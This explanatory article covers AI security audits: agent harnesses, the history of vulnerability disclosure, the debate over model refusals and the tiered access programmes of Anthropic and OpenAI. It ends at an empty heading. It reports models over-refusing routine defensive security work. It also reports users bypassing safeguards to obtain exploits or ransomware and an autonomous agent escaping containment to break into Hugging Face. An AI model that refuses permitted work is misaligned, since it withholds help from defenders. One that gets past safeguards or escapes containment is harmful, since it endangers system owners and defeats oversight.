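# AI Security Audits of Software: Legitimate Use, Proof of Authorisation and Disclosure of Flaws

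## What an AI security audit is, and how software flaws came to be reported

An AI security audit is the use of an AI system to search software for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and, often, propose fixes. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend to allow. Companies have long hired specialists to look for such flaws in source code, and have run scanning programs that match the code against known bad patterns. Large language models now do a growing share of this work, and can cover millions of lines of code in days. Security engineers call such tools dual-use because they can help an owner repair the software or help an intruder who has stolen a copy find ways to attack it.

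Suppose an online shop lets customers view their invoices. Before fetching invoice 1041 from the database, the page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. The missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. Here, a ten-line script could log in and request every invoice number from 1 to 50,000. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. A tester could open two accounts, place an order with one and view its invoice from the other, without exposing any real customer's data. Sophos, a security company, describes a similar flaw in MISP, a widely used open-source platform for threat intelligence.

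In the shop, adding a single loop turns the proof of concept into an exploit. This step usually takes more work for flaws in browsers and operating systems. Project Zero (2019), Google's team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, publishes proof-of-concept code and says an attacker would almost always need to do substantial further work to use it.

### The steps of an audit

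In August 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response and security consulting business, published a full description of the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, which its consultants use (Google Cloud, *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review*, 2026). A harness is ordinary software that calls AI models in a fixed order, gives each one a narrow task and passes its output to the next. Engineers call a model with such a task an agent.

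The pipeline starts by mapping the code. One agent identifies what kind of software it is, reads the documentation and marks folders to skip, such as those that hold only tests. Others examine logins, permissions and the routing of requests. Another agent merges their output into a threat model, which describes the exposed parts of the software and how they connect. The pipeline then halts until a consultant has checked the threat model, because an error in it would affect every later step. Once the consultant approves, agents running on a lightweight model go through the remaining files and list the entry points, where outside input enters the software. For each entry point, another agent gathers the relevant code, because the permission check for a page may be several files away from the page itself.

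Two kinds of agent then propose candidate flaws. The access-control agent examines who can reach each entry point and looks for checks that are missing or that test the wrong identity. It should catch the flaw in the shop's invoice page, which a pattern-matching scanner is unlikely to find because the flaw is a missing line of code. The data-flow agent follows user input to see whether it reaches a function where hostile text could run as a command or a database query. Mandiant wants many candidates at this stage, so it asks the agents for little self-checking and limits the volume with a filter that the consultant sets.

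Several validation agents then test each hypothesis. Mandiant runs them at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers vary more, so that they explore different lines of reasoning. A final agent weighs their verdicts and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, disproven or rejected. A hypothesis is rejected if it does not fit the threat model or is not a vulnerability. These checks address a known weakness of the method, which is that it reports flaws that do not exist. Google gave the same reason for building Mantis, an open-source framework that covers every step from finding a flaw to fixing it. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) reported that Google told developers conventional AI code scanning produced a high rate of false positives and hallucinated vulnerabilities.

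Next the harness merges duplicates and gives each remaining finding a risk rating. Severity depends on both the type of flaw and its location. Google ranks vulnerabilities by how accessible they are and by their "blast radius", roughly the damage that could follow, according to a white paper on its own defences. The invoice flaw would rate high on both, because any customer could use it against every other customer.

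A "confirmed" finding is still only one on which models agree, and Mandiant leaves the decisive test to people. Its consultants reproduce the attack, run proof-of-concept code and discard whatever fails, for instance because a safeguard that the agents overlooked blocks the attack. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that Mandiant's researchers Alex Tselevich and Michael Maturi advise anyone who builds a similar harness to validate findings by hand too. Other systems reproduce attacks automatically, on an isolated copy of the software, because a working exploit can do the same harm to a live system whether a tester or a thief launches it. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender, a security agent that Google sells as a managed service, builds and runs exploits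 in sandboxes under the customer's control.

Mandiant's harness does not repair flaws; Google uses CodeMender for that. An AI-written patch needs its own tests, because it has to fix the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Google requires each AI-written patch for an open-source project to compile and stop the crash without breaking anything else, and during the trial phase engineers review every patch before they submit it.

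Google Cloud reports that in ten months Mandiant used the harness on tens of millions of lines of code and got tens of thousands of findings. Flaws in widely used web extensions and open-source projects led to 12 CVE records (public entries, each with a standard identifier for one vulnerability), and another dozen were still going through disclosure. In one investigation, after thieves had taken a company's source code, Mandiant ran the harness on the same repositories and had more than 100 confirmed critical vulnerabilities in two days. In a simulated attack on a client, the harness found a flaw in the client's web application that let the consultants run their own code and gain their first foothold.

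Mandiant does not report how many of the tens of thousands of findings could be reproduced. It tests the harness on synthetic programs that it wrote itself, because models may have memorised the public test sets, but it does not give the scores. The figures are therefore good evidence that experts with this tool find serious flaws very fast, but weak evidence of how the tool would perform without them. In the theft case, the thieves also had the code, and nothing in the pipeline depends on who runs it.

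### Whose software it is

The steps stay much the same whatever the target. What changes is who can read the source, and who can repair it.

The easiest code to audit is the developer's own, because the developer has the source, can run it in a sandbox and can ship a fix without asking anyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, built a harness for finding vulnerabilities in its own codebase and described it in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). A consultant or contractor who audits a client's code has the same technical access, through a copy that the client supplies. But the auditor holds that copy for the client's purposes, and the client decides what to repair. Much of Mandiant's work is of this kind.

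Licensed closed-source products are harder to audit and fix. A business may depend on a database or an accounting package for years without seeing its source code. An outside auditor has to work from the compiled program or from how it behaves, and the licence may forbid reverse engineering. If the audit finds a flaw, only the vendor can change the product. The customer can at most switch off a feature or shield the system while waiting for a fix.

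Most products also contain open-source components, which are libraries that volunteers or other companies maintain and that anyone may read, copy and change. Cloudflare scanned the open-source projects it depends on along with more than fifty of its own repositories, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Vulnerability Discovery Harness*. A developer who finds a flaw in such a library can patch their own copy right away, but every other product that includes it stays vulnerable until the library's maintainers release a fix and others install it. An audit of one's own product can therefore reveal a flaw in thousands of other products before it is publicly known.

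### How disclosure got its deadlines

Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the debate over disclosing security flaws to 1853, when the locksmith Alfred Hobbs defended open discussion of weak locks. Early computer security tended towards secrecy. From 1989 specialists discussed new flaws on Zardoz, a closed mailing list, and the more cautious of them only hinted at what they had found. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an official channel, has passed reports to vendors since 1988.

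Paul Vixie (1994) defended CERT/CC in a thread on another mailing list, Bugtraq, although the routine he described was unflattering. Attackers find a hole and use it for a while before someone honest notices and tells CERT/CC, which tells the vendors. Some vendors prepare a patch and others ignore the report. CERT/CC then announces the hole without giving details, and the remaining attackers learn that it exists too. In the same thread, Bennett Todd (1994) said that he and others had stopped reporting to CERT/CC because it informed vendors in secret and did nothing for the people who ran the machines. Steve Simmons (1994) quoted with approval a contributor who hoped that the time from discovery to widespread repair might drop from years to months.

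Bugtraq, which dates from 1993, was the main venue for the rival practice of full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman count full disclosure among the ways hackers of the 1990s established themselves as legitimate security experts. The best-known defence is economic. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Bruce Schneier argues that a vulnerability mostly hurts users and costs the vendor little, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem. By his account, vendors ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, sometimes threatening to sue them, and dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details. He says vendors fixed flaws only after researchers published them in full.

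But attackers read the same lists. In 2000 the security researcher Marcus Ranum urged his colleagues to keep vulnerabilities secret and stop writing tools that exploit them. At a conference, David Litchfield showed proof-of-concept code for a flaw in Microsoft's database server. He later realised that the makers of the Slammer worm might have used the code as a template, and he came to doubt that publishing sample code was always worth it, Duo recounts.

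A disclosure deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret until it is fixed. The finder tells the vendor privately and names a date on which publication will follow, whether or not there is a fix. RFPolicy, an early set of guidelines from 2000, asked vendors only to answer within five working days and to stay in touch. In October of that year, Shawn Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC, until then known for its discretion, would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC (2000) explained that 45 days was already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter period would not realistically help. It also rejected silence until a fix arrived, because researchers with no responsible outlet often felt they had to go public to make the vendor act. CERT/CC would still not distribute exploits, which in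 its experience harmed more people than they helped. It kept the right to publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

Vendors preferred a date tied to their own patch. In 2010, Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for private reporting followed by publication together with the fix. Most people now use the term more broadly, for telling the responsible vendor or maintainer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. Two international standards later covered the vendor's side of the process, without imposing a date for publication. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, from checking a report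 to releasing the remedy.

For more than a decade, Google had let vendors decide when flaws were disclosed, and Project Zero calls the results not particularly compelling. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google argued that delay mattered because attackers put far more into this research than defenders and often already know of the flaws its staff find in prominent products. Project Zero, which started in 2014, therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. The policy soon caused a quarrel. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that in January 2015 the team published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft was to release its patch, and did the same to Apple within two weeks. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix about to ship.

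Vendors did start fixing flaws faster. Google (2015) counted 154 fixed Project Zero bugs by February 2015, 85% of them fixed within 90 days, and Willis (2020) put the share of issues fixed under deadline in 2019 at 97.7%. Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities in Project Zero's count in July 2025, only 95 had become public without a patch. There is no control group, and patching was probably improving for other reasons, including automatic updates. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people found. Even so, fixes had previously taken six months or never arrived, and the improvement is too large to be explained by this reordering alone. The threat of publication very likely caused much of it.

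CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell. These practices developed around human researchers, whose skill and time limited the number of finders and reports. A harness that finds a hundred critical flaws in two days loosens both limits, which raises the questions of who may run such an audit and what they must do with the findings.

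## The case for leaving code audits open to every developer

Many programmers and security specialists think that anyone who holds source code should be able to audit it with the best AI on the market, without first proving who they are. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, argued for this in 2026 after two AI products refused to finish a security review of his team's own open-source assistant, OpenWorker. If OpenWorker had flaws, he wrote, "it is better that we find them before an adversary does." In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng recounts that Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible routes of attack and then refused to go further, while Claude Code, which had been running Anthropic's Fable 5, would continue only on a less capable model. His team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, open-weight models that anyone can download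 and run without their makers' supervision.

The argument has four premises:

1. Finding security flaws is an ordinary part of writing software.
2. Owners cannot fix flaws they do not know about.
3. Attackers can use AI tools that never refuse.
4. Those tools are nearly as good at finding flaws as the ones that do refuse.

If all four premises are true, a refusal denies an honest developer an audit but barely hinders an attacker. Advocates often leave the last premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because if the restricted models were far better than the rest, withholding them would deny attackers something valuable.

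### Why developers need to look

Few people dispute that looking for flaws is part of ordinary programming. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that developers should get security feedback while they build, instead of waiting for occasional audits. Anthropic classes secure coding and fixing known flaws as benign uses that its filters should leave alone.

A model cannot verify who owns the code it is asked to audit. OpenAI has pointed out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone preparing a patch or an attack. In Mandiant's theft case, the thieves had the same code as the owner. An owner's need for audits therefore does not by itself justify opening them to everyone with a copy of the code. The case for doing so also depends on what attackers can already do without the restricted models.

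Owners cannot repair flaws they have not found, although finding them is only a start. Devin Maguire of Cycode, a security company, warned in SecurityBrief UK that new flaws arrive faster than any team can sort by hand. A developer whose request is refused may still get a review from a weaker model, so the loss depends on how much weaker that model is. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the older Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Anthropic compared its models, with safeguards off, on about 830 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.8 found at least a memory error that crashed the program in 38.5% of them, against 80% for Mythos 5, the restricted-access counterpart of Fable 5. For this type of flaw, a developer left with the older model might miss half of what the newer one would find.

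### What practitioners could not do

The laboratories stop much security work with safeguard classifiers, automated filters that block requests or outputs they rate as risky, separately from the model's own refusals. Graham Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how one blocked a harmless request in April. He had asked Claude Code to help him identify interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments. He got an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. He applied to the company's verified-access programme, which relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked, and was approved a few days later. He then found that Opus 4.7 would write ransomware for him,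 even though the programme forbids it.

AppSec Santa, a one-person research publication, was studying a worm that had hijacked a release of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool when Claude Code refused to explain how the worm stole credentials. Approval from the same programme took three hours and 27 minutes. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to the same question.

Complaints multiplied when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said the model rejected anything close to security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, said he was downgraded to a weaker model just for asking for secure code. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security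 staff, told CSO that the same thing happened with routine incident response, detection and basic forensics.

In July an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soni and Singh of Reuters reported that leading US models declined to analyse the data from the attack, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. In a post quoted by teiss, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones) everywhere need more powerful models".

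These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they cannot show how often the filters interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5 switches models in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions have nothing to do with security, so that figure does not show it either. Still, the pattern is probably real. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of requests from a student cyber-defence competition, found that models refused defensive requests containing security keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral equivalents.

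How much harm a block does depends mostly on timing. Someone planning an audit can wait an afternoon or a few days for approval, and AppSec Santa's author still thinks the original block was right, because the question looks identical whether a defender or a malware writer asks it. Hugging Face, by contrast, was dealing with a break-in. In that situation the burden falls more heavily on defenders, because attackers choose when to strike and can prepare their tools beforehand. Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, calls this friction the "safety penalty" and advises security teams to track how often their models refuse.

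### How good the unrestricted models are

In PiunikaWeb's (2026) coverage of complaints about Claude's filters, the researcher Tim Becker argued that serious attackers rely on models they host themselves. Attackers can do this with open-weight models, whose safeguards are much easier to remove because a user can retrain the model or delete the code that filters harmful requests (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). It is harder to say how well such models find flaws.

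The most detailed test came in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill), detected a 17-year-old overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, which requires reasoning about how numbers wrap around. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole attack, while Qwen3 32B classed the code as secure.

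Fort works for AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability discovery and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. His test also skipped the hardest step, because he chose the code for the models to inspect. Two days later, after a reader's challenge, he ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the fix every time. Three models reported a flaw in all their runs, so their success on the broken version is weak evidence that they understood the flaw.

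Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), however, reported that three flagship models and two open-source ones all failed to find two of the Mythos flaws without extremely revealing hints. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it also has a commercial interest. The two tests are compatible because recognising a flaw in twenty suspicious lines is much easier than finding those lines in a large codebase. Semgrep's result also places the gap between Mythos and all other models, rather than between open and closed models in general.

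Broader testing suggests that models are improving quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models in 2026. All of them completed its vulnerability-research tasks, and half could build working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% had failed basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. The success of even the open-source and underground models shows that basic skill no longer depends on access to a leading laboratory.

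A good harness narrows the remaining gap. Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that smaller open-source models with more sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models. Fort's experience supports this, since AISLE has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities using a range of models. The fourth premise is therefore roughly right for a skilled team that can build such a harness, but doubtful for someone who can only type a request into a chat window.

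### What the laboratories already allow

Part of the dispute is now out of date. In July 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5 with filters that let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, to help its customers write safer programs. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected the filters to intervene roughly 85% less often than on Fable 5. Anthropic later applied the same rule to Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed code review, threat modelling, patching and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code as work that any user of its general models could do. These rules would allow Ng's request.

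Anthropic still blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, on the grounds that attackers more often lack the source code. Access to source code is a rough proxy for intent, so the block also stops customers who want to check a closed-source product they depend on.

Anthropic has also accepted much of the comparison with rival tools. Its published policy for Fable 5 aimed to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many models could find a flaw, Anthropic considered it beneficial for Fable to find it. In practice, the company also blocked many safer requests as a margin for error. Under this approach, the case for relaxing the filters gets stronger as open-weight models improve.

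The remaining dispute is mostly about the work that follows the first finding of a flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the default model, GPT-5.5, refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a library for building web pages, and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. A verified user got the exploit. Anthropic likewise warns that its filters may interrupt exploit validation, penetration tests (authorised attacks on live systems) and malware analysis. Interrupting malware analysis is odd, because Anthropic's Fable 5 policy lists reverse engineering of malware as benign.

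Advocates of openness have their strongest case when they ask that developers be allowed to confirm that a flaw can be exploited. Mandiant's consultants reproduce the flaws they find, but a developer who may only search for them can end up with a long list of suspicions. Confirming flaws was also at issue in June, when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline after a US order restricted it for foreign nationals. Amazon had bypassed the model's filters and got it to write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security leaders added in an open letter that other models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported.

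### Help for the least skilled attackers

The main objection is that skilled attackers have this capability anyway, but novices are much less likely to. An expert can strip the safeguards from an open model and build a harness for it. A petty criminal may be unable to do either, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

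There is some evidence that filters stop people who copy prompts from forums. SC Media reported that an outside tester tried 30 publicly known ways of tricking Fable 5 and got no help from any single request for attack planning, exploit development or evasion of defences. Trajectory Labs did get Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite Fable's safeguards, but this took a custom harness and five days, and someone using a copied prompt would probably have given up.

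Scale makes the objection stronger. Fort recommends running cheap models across everything, because broad coverage finds more bugs than using one brilliant model on code chosen by guesswork. An attacker can follow the same advice, and needs only one unpatched flaw. The steps that follow finding a flaw are also becoming easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold.

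The best reply is to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. A novice who learns of a memory error in a browser still has to turn it into an attack, and models differ most at that step. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, Opus 5 found crashes almost as often as Mythos 5, but took full control of the program on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Given known Firefox crashes, Opus 5 built a working exploit in 52% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88%. A laboratory can therefore let everyone search for flaws while keeping its filters on exploit development. Software owners would gain more from this than novices, because an owner can fix a flaw without building an attack.

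The reply is weaker for simple flaws. Anyone who learns of the missing check on the online shop's invoices can exploit it by changing a number in a web address. Forescout's results also suggest that a determined novice can find a model elsewhere that writes exploits. Advocates who want exploit validation open to everyone cannot use this reply, because it depends on restricting that step. They would have to show that the obstacles facing novices do very little to stop them, or that an identity check burdens honest developers much more than it did AppSec Santa, which lost an afternoon to it.

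## The case for checking who is asking

OpenAI and Anthropic both run identity checks of this kind, and they defend them for similar reasons. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, so a filter that checks only the text either blocks the tester's work or lets the criminal get the exploit. Both companies therefore look at the user and the work as well.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for its filters, from ordinary defence to ransomware and tools for evading antivirus software, which Anthropic thinks help attackers far more than defenders. The two categories in between are low-risk and high-risk dual-use work. The high-risk category includes developing exploits, getting into a system by an unexpected route and moving from one machine in a network to the next. Security professionals do all of this in a normal penetration test, because the test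 is meant to imitate an attack. Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate case and a harmful one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It planned to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) likewise argues that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from the same month, turns this into a rule that vetting, monitoring and security requirements get stricter as models become more powerful or permissive.

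Checks also make users accountable. If an account belongs to a known person or company, the provider can investigate suspicious activity, move the user to a lower tier or end their access. Helton compares this to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must verify a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer and examine risky customers more closely. He notes that US statutes made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money, whereas no lawsuit had settled, when he wrote in April, whether an AI company is liable for a customer's break-in.

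An identity check can be useful even if some criminals get past it. An attacker who wants the relaxed filters has to show a real identity document, which leaves a trail, forge a document, or take over the account of someone who has already passed the check. Taking over an account is probably the easiest of these, which helps explain why both companies set such detailed rules for how members log in.

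### What the usage policies forbid

Verified access relaxes the filters, but the companies' rules on use still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product. It forbids discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system, network or application without the owner's authorisation. It also forbids breaking in by technical means or by deceiving staff, bypassing logins or monitoring tools without permission, and building automated tools for compromising many systems at once. Malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working, are forbidden too.

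An exception allows lawful security research, testing and tool development if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within the scope of a bug bounty programme or vulnerability disclosure policy. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws to it.

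Under these rules, the developers of the online shop, or a consultant with their permission, may use Claude to look for the missing check on the shop's invoice page. A stranger who used Claude to try invoice numbers on the live site would break the policy, unless the shop had published rules that allow such tests.

Anthropic adds that triggering a filter does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy. Users are also responsible for what their agents do, even when a developer's agent moves from a test server to someone else's system.

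OpenAI makes approved users agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using its services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". The last condition matters most to hired testers, because one with permission to attack a shop's website would break the policy by going on to attack its payroll server.

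### How the programmes grew

OpenAI's programme is the older of the two. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI announced it on 5 February as a pilot, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and acknowledged that earlier restrictions had hindered good-faith work. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It gave the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse a compiled program without its source code. In May it released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

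In the same month, OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider set of security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red.

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April, when it released Opus 4.7, and at first offered a single level of access. On 6 October it introduced three tiers. Members of Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations early access to Mythos, move to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

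### Anthropic's three tiers

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities. It is meant for security staff and is the only tier open to individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. A developer who wants to confirm a suspected flaw with a working exploit may need this tier.

Red Team Access adds penetration testing, exploit development and building offensive tools. A red team plays the attacker against its own organisation or a client. Only organisations can apply, and each may give access to up to 75 people. Specialized Access, with a limit of 25 people, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks.

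All three tiers include Anthropic's newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. All three prohibit extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. They also prohibit denial-of-service attacks, so a company could not use the programme to overload its own website as a test.

Every applicant describes their security work and is verified. Individuals need a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and business registration number. To get Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). It must also replace its API keys, the credentials its programs use to call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier will require phishing-resistant authentication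 and stop accepting long-lived keys.

For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

- An in-house red team has to show that its organisation takes security seriously. It can use the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), a SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's assessment of how a company's controls worked over time) or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Finally, it offers one sign of skill, which can be testers' certifications, public research or a redacted report of an internal test.
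- A government red team gives the same information about its members, authorisation and skill, without the proof of a security programme.
- An established security firm needs one proof in its own name. This can be a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE record, a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams) or a listing among the organisations that assign CVE identifiers.
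- A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services and at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A statement of work sets out what a client has hired the testers to do.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, for instance in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Applicants for this tier must also attest to background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outbound network traffic. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let them do. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

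Most of this evidence shows who the applicant is, and very little shows whose permission they have for a particular test. In-house and government teams confirm that they get authorisation in advance, but the list for an established security firm does not include even that confirmation.

Members have to let Anthropic retain their data, which helps it watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can do internal work under "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store prompts and answers.

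By default, approval covers only an organisation's security work on its own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure that it does on its own behalf. A consultancy that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme if it provides a service without that approval. In an approved service, the consultancy's staff operate Claude, and the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

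Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore also considers defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can.

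### OpenAI's two tiers

Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same work as Anthropic's lowest tier. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and includes models that OpenAI trained for this work. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. In August OpenAI announced both tiers for individuals as well as organisations. It now accepts only organisations for Red, although some individuals have access as an exception.

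The tiers differ widely in how often models comply with advanced requests, such as for chains of exploits or ways around a login. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. In one example, the user asked for a program that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped and Sol refused. Thieves could use such a program to take over people's accounts, so OpenAI has good reason for vetting the people who can ask for it.

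In May OpenAI published two models' responses to a request to try an exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access suggested defensive checks instead, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack. The request didn't show who owned the address. With a permissive model, the main protection for a stranger's website is OpenAI's vetting of the user beforehand and its ability to monitor them afterwards.

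Blue also lags behind on new models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and organisations can call it only from network addresses they have registered.

OpenAI does not publish a detailed list of evidence like Anthropic's. It may ask applicants about their organisation, its cybersecurity capabilities and their planned work. It also considers how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. Persona, a verification company, checks the identity of individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these checks include a government ID and signals such as the health of the user's device.

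Individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy from it. A stolen password alone would therefore not be enough to log in. OpenAI first announced that the key requirement would start on 1 September, but later gave existing users until 1 October.

Approved users may test someone else's systems with explicit authorisation, but they may not share Daybreak with customers or build it into a product. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can put the models into their security products and services.

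| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, validation of flaws | Daybreak Blue: similar work, plus code review |
| Higher tiers | Red Team Access: penetration tests, exploit development. Specialized Access: tests of critical infrastructure | Daybreak Red: advanced assessments, vulnerability research, special cyber models |
| Individuals | Lower tier only | Lower tier only, with some exceptions |
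| Newest models in lower tier | Relaxed filters | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 |
| Evidence for higher tiers | Detailed public list, by type of applicant | General categories of information |
| Data | Retention required, with some exemptions | No zero data retention by default |
| Client work | Separate approval for each service | Partner programme for customer-facing services |

### What applicants have to give up

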